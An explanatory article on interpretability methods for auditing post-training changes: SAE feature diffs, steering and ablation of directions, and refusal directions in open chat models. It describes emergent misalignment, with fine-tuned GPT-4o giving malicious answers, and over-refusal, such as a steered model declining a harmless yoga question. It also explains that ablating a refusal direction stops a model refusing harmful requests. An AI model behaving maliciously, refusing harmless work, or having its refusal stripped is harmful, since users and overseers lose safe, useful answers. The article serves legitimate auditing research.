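# Persona and refusal directions behind the many feature changes of post-training

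## How post-training changes are measured, and what it means for a direction to drive them

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents. Post-training is all the training after that, which uses example answers, preferences between answers, and rewards to turn the model into an assistant. One common post-training step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Developers repeat such steps whenever they update a model, and an update can change behaviour they didn't mean to change. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model that became sycophantic in April 2025.

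Auditors mostly rely on behavioural tests, which cover only the risks their writers thought of. Model diffing instead compares the insides of two related models to find what training changed, much as a programmer reviews only the lines that differ between two versions of a program. According to Anthropic, a single comparison can surface thousands of features (the units into which these tools break down a model's internal state), and only a small fraction may correspond to real risks. That is too many features to study for every update.

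Several experiments suggest that much of the change from post-training may come from a few directions in the model's internal state, such as one for refusing requests and one for playing a malicious character. If so, an auditor could measure the model along those few directions instead of checking every changed feature. Whether that is safe depends on what "come from" means, and researchers have used the phrase for claims that need quite different evidence.

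### Activations, features and the simplest diff

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. The small Gemma model in Chopra (2026), *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, has 26 layers and 1,152 numbers per activation. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look at directions, which are unit vectors in the space of activations and can combine all 1,152 numbers.

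A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a feature. The encoder computes a score for every feature, a threshold sets the low scores to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions of the features that remain, each multiplied by its score. In the version that Chopra uses,

$$z = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\tau\big((h-b_{\rm dec})W_{\rm enc}+b_{\rm enc}\big), \qquad \hat h = zW_{\rm dec}+b_{\rm dec}$$

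where $h$ is the activation, $z$ holds the scores, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ come from training, which pushes $\hat h$ towards $h$ while keeping most features inactive. JumpReLU keeps a score that exceeds the feature's threshold $\tau$ and replaces any other score with zero.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, $h=(3,4)$, and a dictionary has three features with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The offsets are zero, every threshold is 4.5, and the encoder scores each feature by its dot product with $h$, which gives 3, 4 and 5. Only the last score exceeds the threshold, and the decoder returns $5\times(0.6,0.8)=(3,4)$, so one active feature describes the activation completely. Real dictionaries have far more features than the activation has dimensions. Those for the small Gemma model have between 16,384 and 262,144 features.

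The simplest model diff runs both models on the same prompts, averages each feature's score, and subtracts:

$$\Delta_j = \bar z_j^{\,\rm after} - \bar z_j^{\,\rm before}$$

If a feature's average activation rises from 0.2 before training to 1.5 after, the difference is 1.3. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ranked the 2.1 million features of a GPT-4o dictionary by this difference after brief, narrow fine-tunes, and kept 1,000 candidates for closer study.

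Some diffs are less scattered. In a fine-tune on mathematics problems, *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found the changes concentrated in a small subset of features. Zeroing those features made the model's mathematics scores drop quickly, while zeroing random ones did not. Chopra found features for program code changing in fine-tunes on arithmetic and on logical inference, though neither involves code. Part of the scatter may come from the thresholds, since one small shift can push many features across them.

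The subtraction also assumes that one dictionary fits both models. Wang and colleagues expected this to hold because their fine-tuning was short. They warn that real post-training may be longer and broader and might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models together.

### Making a direction, reading it, and changing it

The usual recipe for a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects activations $A$ from cases that show some behaviour and activations $B$ from cases that do not, averages each set, and subtracts:

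$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{h\in A}h-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{h\in B}h, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

Suppose two refused requests give the activations $(4,5)$ and $(6,7)$, and two answered requests give $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$. The averages are $(5,6)$ and $(2,2)$. Their difference $r$ is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the unit vector $\hat r$ is $(0.6,0.8)$.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) obtained refusal directions this way from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The same subtraction gives a persona vector when one set of answers shows a character trait and the other does not. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, subtracting the average activations for role-played characters from those for the model's default assistant character to get the Assistant Axis.

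Once researchers have found a direction, they rely almost entirely on three operations. The table applies each to the activation $h=(2,1)$, using the direction $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$.

| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, the model's "reading" on the direction | $\hat r\cdot h$ | $1.2+0.8=2$ |
| Steering, here with strength $\alpha=5$ | $h+\alpha\hat r$ | $(5,5)$, whose reading is 7 |
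| Ablation | $h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$ | $(0.8,-0.6)$, whose reading is 0 |

Steering with a negative strength lowers the reading instead of raising it. A large enough push in almost any direction produces gibberish, so Wang and colleagues tuned the strength so that at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent. Arditi and colleagues steer at only one layer but ablate at every layer, which prevents later layers from adding the component back.

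Not every difference in means steers well. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of how cleanly the two sets of activations separate are strong predictors of steering success. This evidence is correlational and does not show that the model uses the separation.

### Principal components and variance explained

A difference in means needs two sets that somebody chose in advance. Principal component analysis needs only one set of vectors, for example the change in activation at each of 2,000 tokens. It subtracts the average vector, finds the direction along which the remaining vectors spread most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to that, and so on. These directions are the principal components. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the sum of squared readings along component $i$, the variance explained by that component is

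$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

Suppose four tokens have the changes $(3,4)$, $(-3,-4)$, $(0.8,-0.6)$ and $(-0.8,0.6)$, which average to zero. Along $(0.6,0.8)$, the changes have projections 5, −5, 0 and 0, whose squares sum to 50. Along $(0.8,-0.6)$, the projections are 0, 0, 1 and −1, whose squares sum to 2. The first principal component, $(0.6,0.8)$, therefore explains 50/52, or about 96 percent, of the variance.

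Subtracting the average removes any shift that all tokens share. If training had also added $(30,40)$ to every token, the answer would still be 96 percent. Steering makes exactly this kind of change, adding the same vector to every token. A figure for variance explained can therefore leave out the largest part of a change. Chopra computes the figure in this centred form, so his numbers describe only how the changes differ between tokens.

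The figure also depends on which vectors go into the set. Lu and colleagues averaged activations for hundreds of characters that three models played, and found that between 4 and 19 components explain 70 percent of the variance among those averages. But the components of the same persona space explain only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance in activations on 18,777 ordinary chat answers. The rest presumably reflects topic and syntax.

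### Four tests for a direction

Much of the evidence on directions comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers leads to broad malicious behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nature Asia's Japanese press summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026 gives a rate of about 20 percent on a particular set of unrelated questions, against 0 percent for the original model. According to a summary of the controls in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational framing. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned base models, which have had no post-training. These gave misaligned answers 58 percent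 of the time when the conversation format cast the model as an assistant, but under 6 percent when it cast the model as a second user, an early hint that the effect depends partly on the character a model plays.

Say that somebody now proposes a direction as the driver of this change, or of any other. Four tests bear on the proposal.

1. *Share.* What share of the change in activations lies along the direction? For changes $\Delta_i$ this is $\sum_i(\hat r\cdot\Delta_i)^2/\sum_i\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2$, with no average subtracted. A single change of $(2,2,1)$ has squared length 9, of which 4 lies along $(1,0,0)$, so the share is 44 percent.
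2. *Sufficiency.* Does adding the direction to the original model reproduce the new behaviour?
3. *Necessity.* Does removing the direction from the changed model undo that behaviour?
4. *Absence from harmless fine-tunes.* Does the shift fail to appear when the same model trains on comparable but harmless data? Wang and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct advice in the same domains where they also trained it on bad advice. Without such a control, a direction that moves in every fine-tune, say because all the training answers share a format, could pass for a sign of misalignment.

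Arditi and colleagues call their direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". That is a fair description of their tests on finished chat models, where ablating the direction reduced refusals and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. But they did not compare a model before and after post-training, so an auditor cannot tell from these interventions alone how much of what post-training changed lies along that direction.

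### Why one pass does not imply another

A direction can steer a behaviour even if training changed that behaviour through a different mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this with a tiny network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The network turns an input $x$ into the activation $(x,0,x)$ and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals $x$. The second entry is zero on every input, but changing it would change the output, so they call its direction dormant.

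Now suppose training alters this network so that the input 1 gives $(1,0,5)$ instead of $(1,0,1)$, and the output rises from 1 to 5. Steering the original network by adding 2 to the second entry gives $(1,2,1)$, and the output is again 5. The direction along the second entry passes on sufficiency, because steering along it reproduces the new behaviour exactly. It fails on share, because the change that training made is $(0,0,4)$, none of which lies along the second entry. It also fails on necessity, because ablating the second entry from the trained network leaves the output at 5.

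*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 before and after it was trained to be less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training barely changed the weight vectors that promote toxic words, and they could still elicit toxic text from the trained model. It reduced toxicity through many tiny changes that worked together. Steering with those vectors would therefore produce toxic text without showing what training had done.

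A large effect also does not prove that a direction drives a behavior. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction within one layer component so that copying the activation's value along it from one sentence to another would change which of two names the model predicts. This cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, whereas copying the component's entire activation raised it by 8 percent. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect later layers, the cut shrank to 13.5 percent, which they take as a sign that the original intervention had activated a dormant pathway.

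*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that other researchers dispute that reading, but its own result has the same implication for an auditor. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of the separate parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Training methods that reward a larger effect select such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the reward to target the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. A difference in means is safer because it is not fitted to an effect. However, Arditi and colleagues choose their final direction from many candidates by how well it switches refusal off and on, which introduces a weaker form of the same selection for large effects.

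Steering also cannot single out one direction. For small pushes, the change in output is $\alpha Jv$, where $v$ is the steering vector and the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each entry of the activation. Adding any vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0=0$ to $v$ leaves this change the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that infinitely many different vectors steer identically. In the tiny network above, the first entry never reaches the output, so adding $(5,2,0)$ has exactly the same effect as adding $(0,2,0)$. But the activation $(1,0,1)$ has a projection of 0.93 on the first of these vectors (scaled to unit length) and 0 on the second. An auditor who picked a vector only because it steers well could therefore be reading something that has no effect on behaviour.

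The experiments in that paper are less persuasive than the algebra. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors in two open models and found negligible differences in traits such as politeness. Raw differences in means are usually much longer than 1, and adding a vector of length 1 to one that long barely changes its direction. They also report that two sentiment vectors pointing in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) had nearly the same effect, but this could equally mean that neither had much effect.

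Removing a direction can also give misleading results. Makelov and colleagues point to earlier work on backup components, parts of a model that are normally idle and take over when something else stops working. These can make a direction look unnecessary when the model ordinarily depends on it. Removal can also make a direction look responsible for a change it didn't drive. If a direction carries the topic of the question, removing it may well stop a fine-tuned model from giving bad medical advice, even if training had not moved it, but it would also stop the original model from giving good advice.

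A direction's share of the total change is the least informative measure of its effect on behaviour. Chopra found that many of the features closest to the main direction of change had no evident relation to the training task. A full post-training update teaches many things at once, so a direction could completely control one dangerous behaviour and still account for very little of the total change. Narrow experiments make such a direction look easier to find than it is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that with a narrow dataset and a prominent behaviour, the misaligned features were likely to be among the most visible changes.

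### Few directions in activations, low rank in weights

"Low-dimensional" can describe the change in a model's weights or the change in its activations, and the first can be low-dimensional when the second is not. A LoRA adapter is a weight change restricted to a product of two thin matrices. In the smallest case, rank 1, it replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W+ba^{\top}$, which adds $(a\cdot h)\,b$ to the output for an input $h$. With $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0.6,0.8)$, the adapter adds $(1.2,1.6)$ to the output for the input $(2,1)$ and $(3,4)$ to the output for $(5,0)$. Both additions lie along $b$, but the layers that follow are not linear and can spread this one-dimensional change over many directions. Wang and colleagues cite parallel work by Turner and colleagues in which a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix was enough for emergent misalignment. A very small weight change can therefore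 cause it, but the activations in later layers may still have changed in more than one direction.

A full-rank weight change can also produce changes along a single direction. Adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry of a two-by-two weight matrix is a full-rank change, and it adds $0.1h$ to the output for each input $h$. If all the inputs lie along $(0.6,0.8)$, so do all the changes. Chopra let fine-tuning alter every weight of the small Gemma model, with no restriction on rank, and in three of his four tasks a single component still explained between 68 and 79 percent of the centred change at layer 7. At layer 22, the leading component explained only 17 to 33 percent. The number of directions that matter therefore depends on the layer, even for the same update.

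For toxicity, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) traced weights and activations together. In Llama-3.1-8B, four groups of neurons jointly lowered the projection on a toxicity direction during preference training. Some neurons that pushed towards toxicity became less active, and others that pushed against it became more active. Although the cause was spread over many neurons, their combined effect could be measured along one direction.

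## Fine-tuning a small Gemma model: many features switch while activations barely turn

Brief fine-tuning can change which features are active on a token while barely changing the direction of the activation. Chopra measured both effects in Gemma 3 1B IT, a one-billion-parameter model from Google. He fine-tuned four copies of it: one on logical inference between sentences (the MultiNLI dataset), one on school arithmetic (GSM8K), one on refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and one on calling software tools. He trained the first three copies on 2,000 examples each and the tool-calling copy on only 50.

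All four copies started from an instruction-tuned ("IT") model, which had already been through Google's post-training and presumably refused most harmful requests. The results therefore apply to small updates to a finished assistant and provide little evidence about the much larger step from text predictor to assistant.

### How far the activations and features moved

During and after training, Chopra ran each copy on 100 held-out examples (13 for tool calling) and compared its activations with the original model's at layers 7, 13 and 22. His measure was cosine similarity, $h\cdot h'/(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert)$, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. He averaged it over tokens, then did the same for the vectors of feature scores, using SAEs that he kept frozen throughout. These are the values at the end of training, with the largest dictionary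 (262,144 features):

| Fine-tune | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 13 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 13 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Safety | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

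The activations never fall below 0.96, while the features fall as low as 0.557. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 0.509, with no explanation for the difference. Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the activations hides a large change.

But 0.96 is further from 1 than it looks. Suppose training adds a vector $d$ at right angles to the activation $h$, and let $t$ be the length of $d$ divided by the length of $h$. Then

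$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}, \qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.96^2}-1}\approx 0.29$$

so the change is 29 percent as long as the activation. A cosine of 0.996 corresponds to 9 percent and 0.998 to 6 percent. For small changes the cosine drops by only about half of $t^2$, which makes it a poor measure of whether anything happened.

Cosine similarity can also miss changes when a few dimensions are much larger than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few such "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between tokens in language models. If one entry of an activation is 200 and the other 1,151 are around 1, those 1,151 could all change to unrelated values of similar size and the cosine would still be about 0.97. Chopra gives no breakdown by dimension, so it's unclear how much this affects his figures.

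### How one shift switches many features

The input to feature $j$, before its threshold is applied, is $a_j = w_j\cdot h+b_j$, where $w_j$ is the feature's column of the encoder matrix. Adding a single vector $d$ to the activation $h$ changes this input to $a_j+w_j\cdot d$. This shifts the input of every feature, mostly by a little, but a feature switches on or off only if its input crosses its threshold.

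In the earlier dictionary with the three directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ and thresholds of 4.5, the activation $(3,4)$ gives the inputs 3, 4 and 5, so only the third feature is active. Adding $(-1.17,0.88)$, which is at right angles to $(3,4)$ and 29 percent as long, changes the inputs to 1.83, 4.88 and 5, and the second feature switches on. The cosine between the two activations is 0.96, but the cosine between their feature scores, $(0,0,5)$ and $(0,4.88,5)$, is 0.72.

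In a large dictionary, many features sit close to their thresholds. The dictionaries in this experiment come from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which includes versions trained with targets of 10, 50 and 150 active features per token. Chopra used the "medium" setting, presumably 50. Suppose the inputs to the 262,144 features on a token follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and all features share one threshold. For 50 features to be active, the threshold must lie $3.55s$ above the mean, and the inputs to the active features then exceed it by only $0.25s$ on average.

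If the activation turns in a random direction until its cosine with the original is 0.96, each input moves by a random amount, typically $0.28s$, which is slightly more than the average margin. About 21 of the 50 active features switch off, about 21 others switch on, and the feature-level cosine drops to about 0.59. The same calculation gives a feature-level cosine of 0.70 when the activation cosine is 0.98, and 0.86 when it is 0.996.

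Some of these estimates are surprisingly close to the measured values. For logical inference, Chopra measured 0.557 and 0.874, where the calculation gives 0.59 and 0.86. For safety at layer 22, he measured 0.707, against an estimate of 0.70. The fit is worse for arithmetic at layer 22 (0.708 against 0.63) and poor for tool calling (0.873 against 0.67). Real inputs surely don't follow a bell curve, but a random turn could still plausibly produce feature changes on this scale. To show that fine-tuning had rewritten particular concepts, Chopra would have needed to compare its effects with those of random shifts of the same length, and he reports no such comparison.

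Chopra may also have made a mistake in computing the features. McDougall and colleagues fold the decoder's offset into the encoder before release, so that users don't have to subtract it. The formula in Chopra's paper subtracts it anyway. If his code does too, every feature's input is off by a fixed amount, both before and after training, and the wrong features are near their thresholds. His code is public, so somebody could check this quickly.

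### From a matrix of changes to a list of features

Chopra then asks which directions the change follows and which features each direction switches. The procedure has six steps:

1. Subtract each token's activation in the original model from its activation in the fine-tuned model, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix.
2. Subtract the average row from every row, and keep at most 2,000 random rows.
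3. Find the principal components with a singular value decomposition, $\tilde\Delta=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The rows of $V^{\top}$ are the components $v_i$, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds their sizes $\sigma_i$. Retain components until they explain 90 percent of the variance, up to a maximum of 50.
4. For each retained component, add $(\sigma_i/\sqrt N)\,v_i$ to 500 activations of the original model, where $N$ is the number of rows. This is a push of one standard deviation.
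5. Count how many features switch on or off per token.
6. Flag the components with unusually high counts, and list the ten features that each of them switches most often.

If four tokens have readings of 5, −5, 0 and 0 on a component, then $\sigma_i=\sqrt{50}$ and the push has length $\sqrt{50/4}\approx3.5$.

In the safety fine-tune, the leading component explains 89.3 percent of the variance at layer 7, against 68 to 79 percent in the other three fine-tunes. At layer 22 it explains 20.3 percent, within the others' range of 17 to 33 percent. There are reasons to doubt that one direction drives most of the early-layer change in a safety fine-tune, although the 89.3 percent looks like good evidence for it.

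Step 2 removes any shift that all tokens share, which is the most obvious candidate for a single driving direction. Centring removes less of the movement when it varies between tokens. If training moves two answer tokens by $(6,8)$ and doesn't move two question tokens, the average change is $(3,4)$ and the centred changes are $(3,4)$ and $(-3,-4)$. The component $(0.6,0.8)$ then explains all of the variance and points in the same direction as the average. Chopra reports neither the length of the average change nor its angle to the leading component, so his figures fit either case.

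The other worry is that a few odd tokens produce the high share at layer 7. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes "massive activations", entries that often exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude and occur on only a few tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports them in Gemma 3 1B, the model studied here, and shows that they are much larger when the text begins with the special marker that normally opens it.

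Owen and colleagues' definition requires the largest entry to be at least 1,000 times the median. One such entry makes a vector of 1,152 numbers roughly 20 times as long as an ordinary one. If fine-tuning changes all activations by the same proportion, the change on a token with such an entry is also about 20 times as long. The model processes text from left to right, so the opening marker's activation is the same in every text, and so is the change from training.

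Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 rows come from opening markers, each with a change of length 20 in the same direction, and that the other 1,980 tokens have changes of length 1 in unrelated directions. After centring, the squared changes sum to 7,920 along the markers' direction and to about 1,980 across all other directions. One percent of the tokens would account for 80 percent of the variance, even though no single direction matters on ordinary text.

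McDougall and colleagues exclude special tokens when they evaluate their dictionaries, but Chopra's formulas cover all token positions, and he mentions no exclusion. The leading component's share shrinks with depth, which counts against this explanation because massive activations in Gemma 3 1B grow with depth, according to Owen and colleagues. But ordinary tokens also change far more at layer 22 than at layer 7, which could outweigh the growth in massive activations. Rerunning the decomposition without the opening markers would probably settle the question.

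### The claim that safety training acts early

Chopra concludes that safety training, unlike his other fine-tunes, mostly disrupts early layers. After safety training, he counts 30 switched features at layer 7 compared with 10 at layer 22, a ratio of 3. The other three fine-tunes have ratios between 0.2 and 1.

Step 6 lists ten features for each flagged component, so every total is ten times the number of flagged components, not a count of all the features that switched. The finding amounts to three flagged components at layer 7 compared with one at layer 22.

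Even the three flagged components are probably an artefact of the flagging rule. The rule flags a component if its count is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of the retained components, and if none qualifies, it flags the top five. Among three numbers, none can be more than 1.41 standard deviations above the mean (the extreme case is 1, 0, 0), so if only three components were retained, none could qualify and the rule would flag all three. Three components could pass the threshold only if at least ten were retained. The leading component alone explains 89.3 percent of the variance and the procedure stops at 90 percent, so it very likely retained far fewer than ten. If so, the safety fine-tune got its high count at layer 7 because its change there was unusually concentrated, which is hardly a sign of wider disruption.

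The similarity figures don't support the claim either. Safety training turned the activations at layer 7 less than the arithmetic and inference fine-tunes did. Its feature-level similarity was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, so it changed late layers more, as the other fine-tunes did.

The listed features also show little sign of a refusal direction. Chopra had GPT-5.4-mini sort short descriptions of the features into seven groups. For the safety fine-tune at layer 7, it put two of the 30 features in the safety group and five in the persona group, which covers greetings, apologies and offers of help. At layer 22, it put none of the ten in either group. This is weak evidence against a refusal direction, since centring may have removed it and a model that already refuses has little to learn from more refusals.

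The paper doesn't connect the components to behaviour. Chopra doesn't report how often the model refused before and after training, and he doesn't steer with the leading components or ablate them while the model generates text. The arithmetic and inference fine-tunes could have served as harmless controls for the safety one, but he doesn't report the angles between the different tasks' leading components. If the layer 7 components were nearly the same for all four tasks, an auditor could learn nothing about safety from them.

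### A mathematics fine-tune with concentrated changes

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* seems to contradict this, reporting that fine-tuning mainly affects a small subset of features. The experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, for ten passes over LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 74.7 to 81.3 percent.

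According to *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, 100 of the 28,672 features at layer 25 accounted for 25 percent of the total change. An even spread would have given them 0.35 percent. On average, each of these 100 features changed about 95 times as much as one of the others, but the other 28,572 together still accounted for 75 percent of the change.

Zeroing the most-shifted features hurts the model's mathematics more than zeroing random ones, but this could be because they are more active on mathematical text, rather than because training changed them. Most features that shift a lot on mathematical text are active on it, while a random feature from a sparse dictionary is nearly always inactive. Equally active features that barely shifted would be a fairer control.

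Another experiment in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* comes closer to testing sufficiency. The researchers first predicted which features would shift by putting worked solutions into the original model's prompt. Of the 100 features that moved most under prompting, 57 were also among the top 100 after fine-tuning. The researchers then froze the model and trained only small added layers that read the predicted features. With 3,000 features at each of five layers, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 76.9 percent, whereas 3,000 random features gave 74.0 percent. The selected features helped, but they recovered only 2.2 of the 6.6 points that ordinary fine-tuning gained, and the experiment used thousands of features rather than a few directions.

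I think the two papers can both be right, because they measure different things.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* adds up the feature changes, which gives most weight to features that moved far. Chopra's similarity scores and switch counts also reflect the many weak features that crossed a threshold. A single shift $d$ would produce both patterns, since $w_j\cdot d$ is large for the few features whose encoder columns line up with $d$ and small for the thousands that don't. But a hundred separate changes could also produce them, so we can't tell from either paper how many directions training used.

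They also disagree less than it seems about which features change, because they sorted features into different categories. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, 93 percent of the top 100 predicted features were labelled mathematical, but the labelling model could label features only as mathematics, code or general dialogue. Chopra's scheme had a separate category for unrelated trivia, and many features fell into it.

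The results on side effects may be more useful to an auditor. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on mathematics lowered its engineering results on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, by 9.8 percent. Across subjects, the change in exam results had a correlation of 0.61 with the similarity between raw activations before and after training, and 0.79 with a score based on the predicted features. Raw activations are therefore more informative than the Gemma cosines suggest, at least when compared subject by subject.

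### The same measurements after full post-training

Both experiments made small changes to finished chat models. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) instead compared six pretrained models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with their chat versions, on identical tokens. On 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the layer, the two versions' activations had a cosine below 0.9. By the right-angle calculation, the change on those tokens was more than 48 percent as long as the activation.

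On those tokens, 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. The dictionaries allow 100 active features per token, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues selected these tokens because their activations had changed a lot, so the overlap is probably higher on the remaining tokens.

Dictionaries trained on the pretrained models still described the chat models fairly well. On the same chat text, the share of variance they failed to reconstruct rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points when the activations came from the chat model instead of the pretrained model, though the dictionaries might fail after much longer training. So many features also switch in full post-training, and this doesn't require new features. But Galichin and colleagues did not run a principal component analysis on the changes, so these experiments don't show whether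 the 68 to 89 percent at layer 7 would hold for a full update.

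## Refusal: one direction or several

The claim that a single direction controls a behaviour became prominent through work on refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had gone through preference training and others only through fine-tuning on example answers. In every model, a single direction was enough to switch refusal off and on.

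Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction at every layer and at every chat-format token between the request and the answer. Each candidate is a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, so it could represent harm as easily as refusal. In one example that hints at this, Gemma 7B with the direction added declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". They acknowledge that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", and they describe the paper as an existence proof. It leaves open whether other directions would work equally well.

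### Cones of refusal directions

Many others do, according to Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Instead of averaging activations, they used an optimiser to look for vectors that meet two conditions. Adding more of the vector must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. They then looked for whole regions in which every vector meets both conditions. Each region is a cone:

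$$\mathcal R_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

The $b_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and the $\lambda_i$ are non-negative numbers. With $N=1$, the cone is a single direction. With $N=2$, $b_1=(1,0)$ and $b_2=(0,1)$, it is a quarter of the plane, which contains $(0.6,0.8)$ but not $(0.6,-0.8)$. The formula excludes negative $\lambda_i$ because the opposite of a refusal direction should make refusal less likely.

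Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured their effect on refusal. The effect weakened as the number of dimensions rose, especially for the least effective directions sampled, and in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 the gains stopped at four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, possibly because their activations have more room for separate directions (5,120 numbers in the largest model, against 1,536 in the smallest).

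A cone of refusal directions can exist even if the model has only one rule for refusing. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two entries of its activation add up to more than 5. A harmful request gives $(3,4)$ and a harmless one gives $(0,0)$. Removing the first entry from $(3,4)$ leaves a sum of 4, removing the second leaves 3, and removing any direction between them leaves at most 4, so the model stops refusing. Adding a vector of length 6 along any of these directions to $(0,0)$ gives a sum of at least 6, so the model refuses. Every direction in the quarter-plane therefore passes both tests, even though the rule depends only on the activation's component along the diagonal.

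The search also made the directions likely to act alike. Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target responses with the ordinary difference-in-means direction, then optimised every new direction to reproduce its effects. They list the shared targets as a limitation.

One of their experiments does suggest more than one rule. In the small Gemma 2 model, they tried several directions from the four-dimensional cone on each harmful request and kept the most effective. This stopped refusals more often than taking the best of the same number of random answers under one optimised direction, although the advantage disappeared with larger samples. In the two-entry example, removing the diagonal brings the sum to zero on every request, so trying other directions could not help. They also found some directions that barely affect one another when removed, which is harder to explain with a single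 rule.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse some requests that aren't harmful. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concern hate speech, crime or unqualified professional advice, while others concern questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. Each direction is the difference between the mean activations on 32 requests that the model should decline and on 32 harmless ones.

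In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly orthogonal. The directions for safety-related refusals clustered together, apart from those for missing abilities or missing information. Different samples of the same kind gave nearly the same direction, with average cosines above 0.95, so the differences between kinds aren't sampling noise. But some of them may not be differences in how the model refuses. A direction computed from hate-speech requests also contains whatever else separates hate speech from ordinary questions, such as its topic, and resampling wouldn't remove that because the new requests would have the same topic.

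Joad and colleagues then steered the models with each direction on 200 test requests, half of which deserved a refusal. They chose the requests so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. With any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of the requests that deserved it and 93 to 100 percent of those that didn't. They conclude that all the directions work as one control, which makes the model refuse more requests of both kinds.

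These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because any vector strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything would produce them. Results at lower strengths are more informative. The directions for missing abilities and missing information took effect a little more slowly there, but followed the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which did almost nothing and left both rates near 50 percent.

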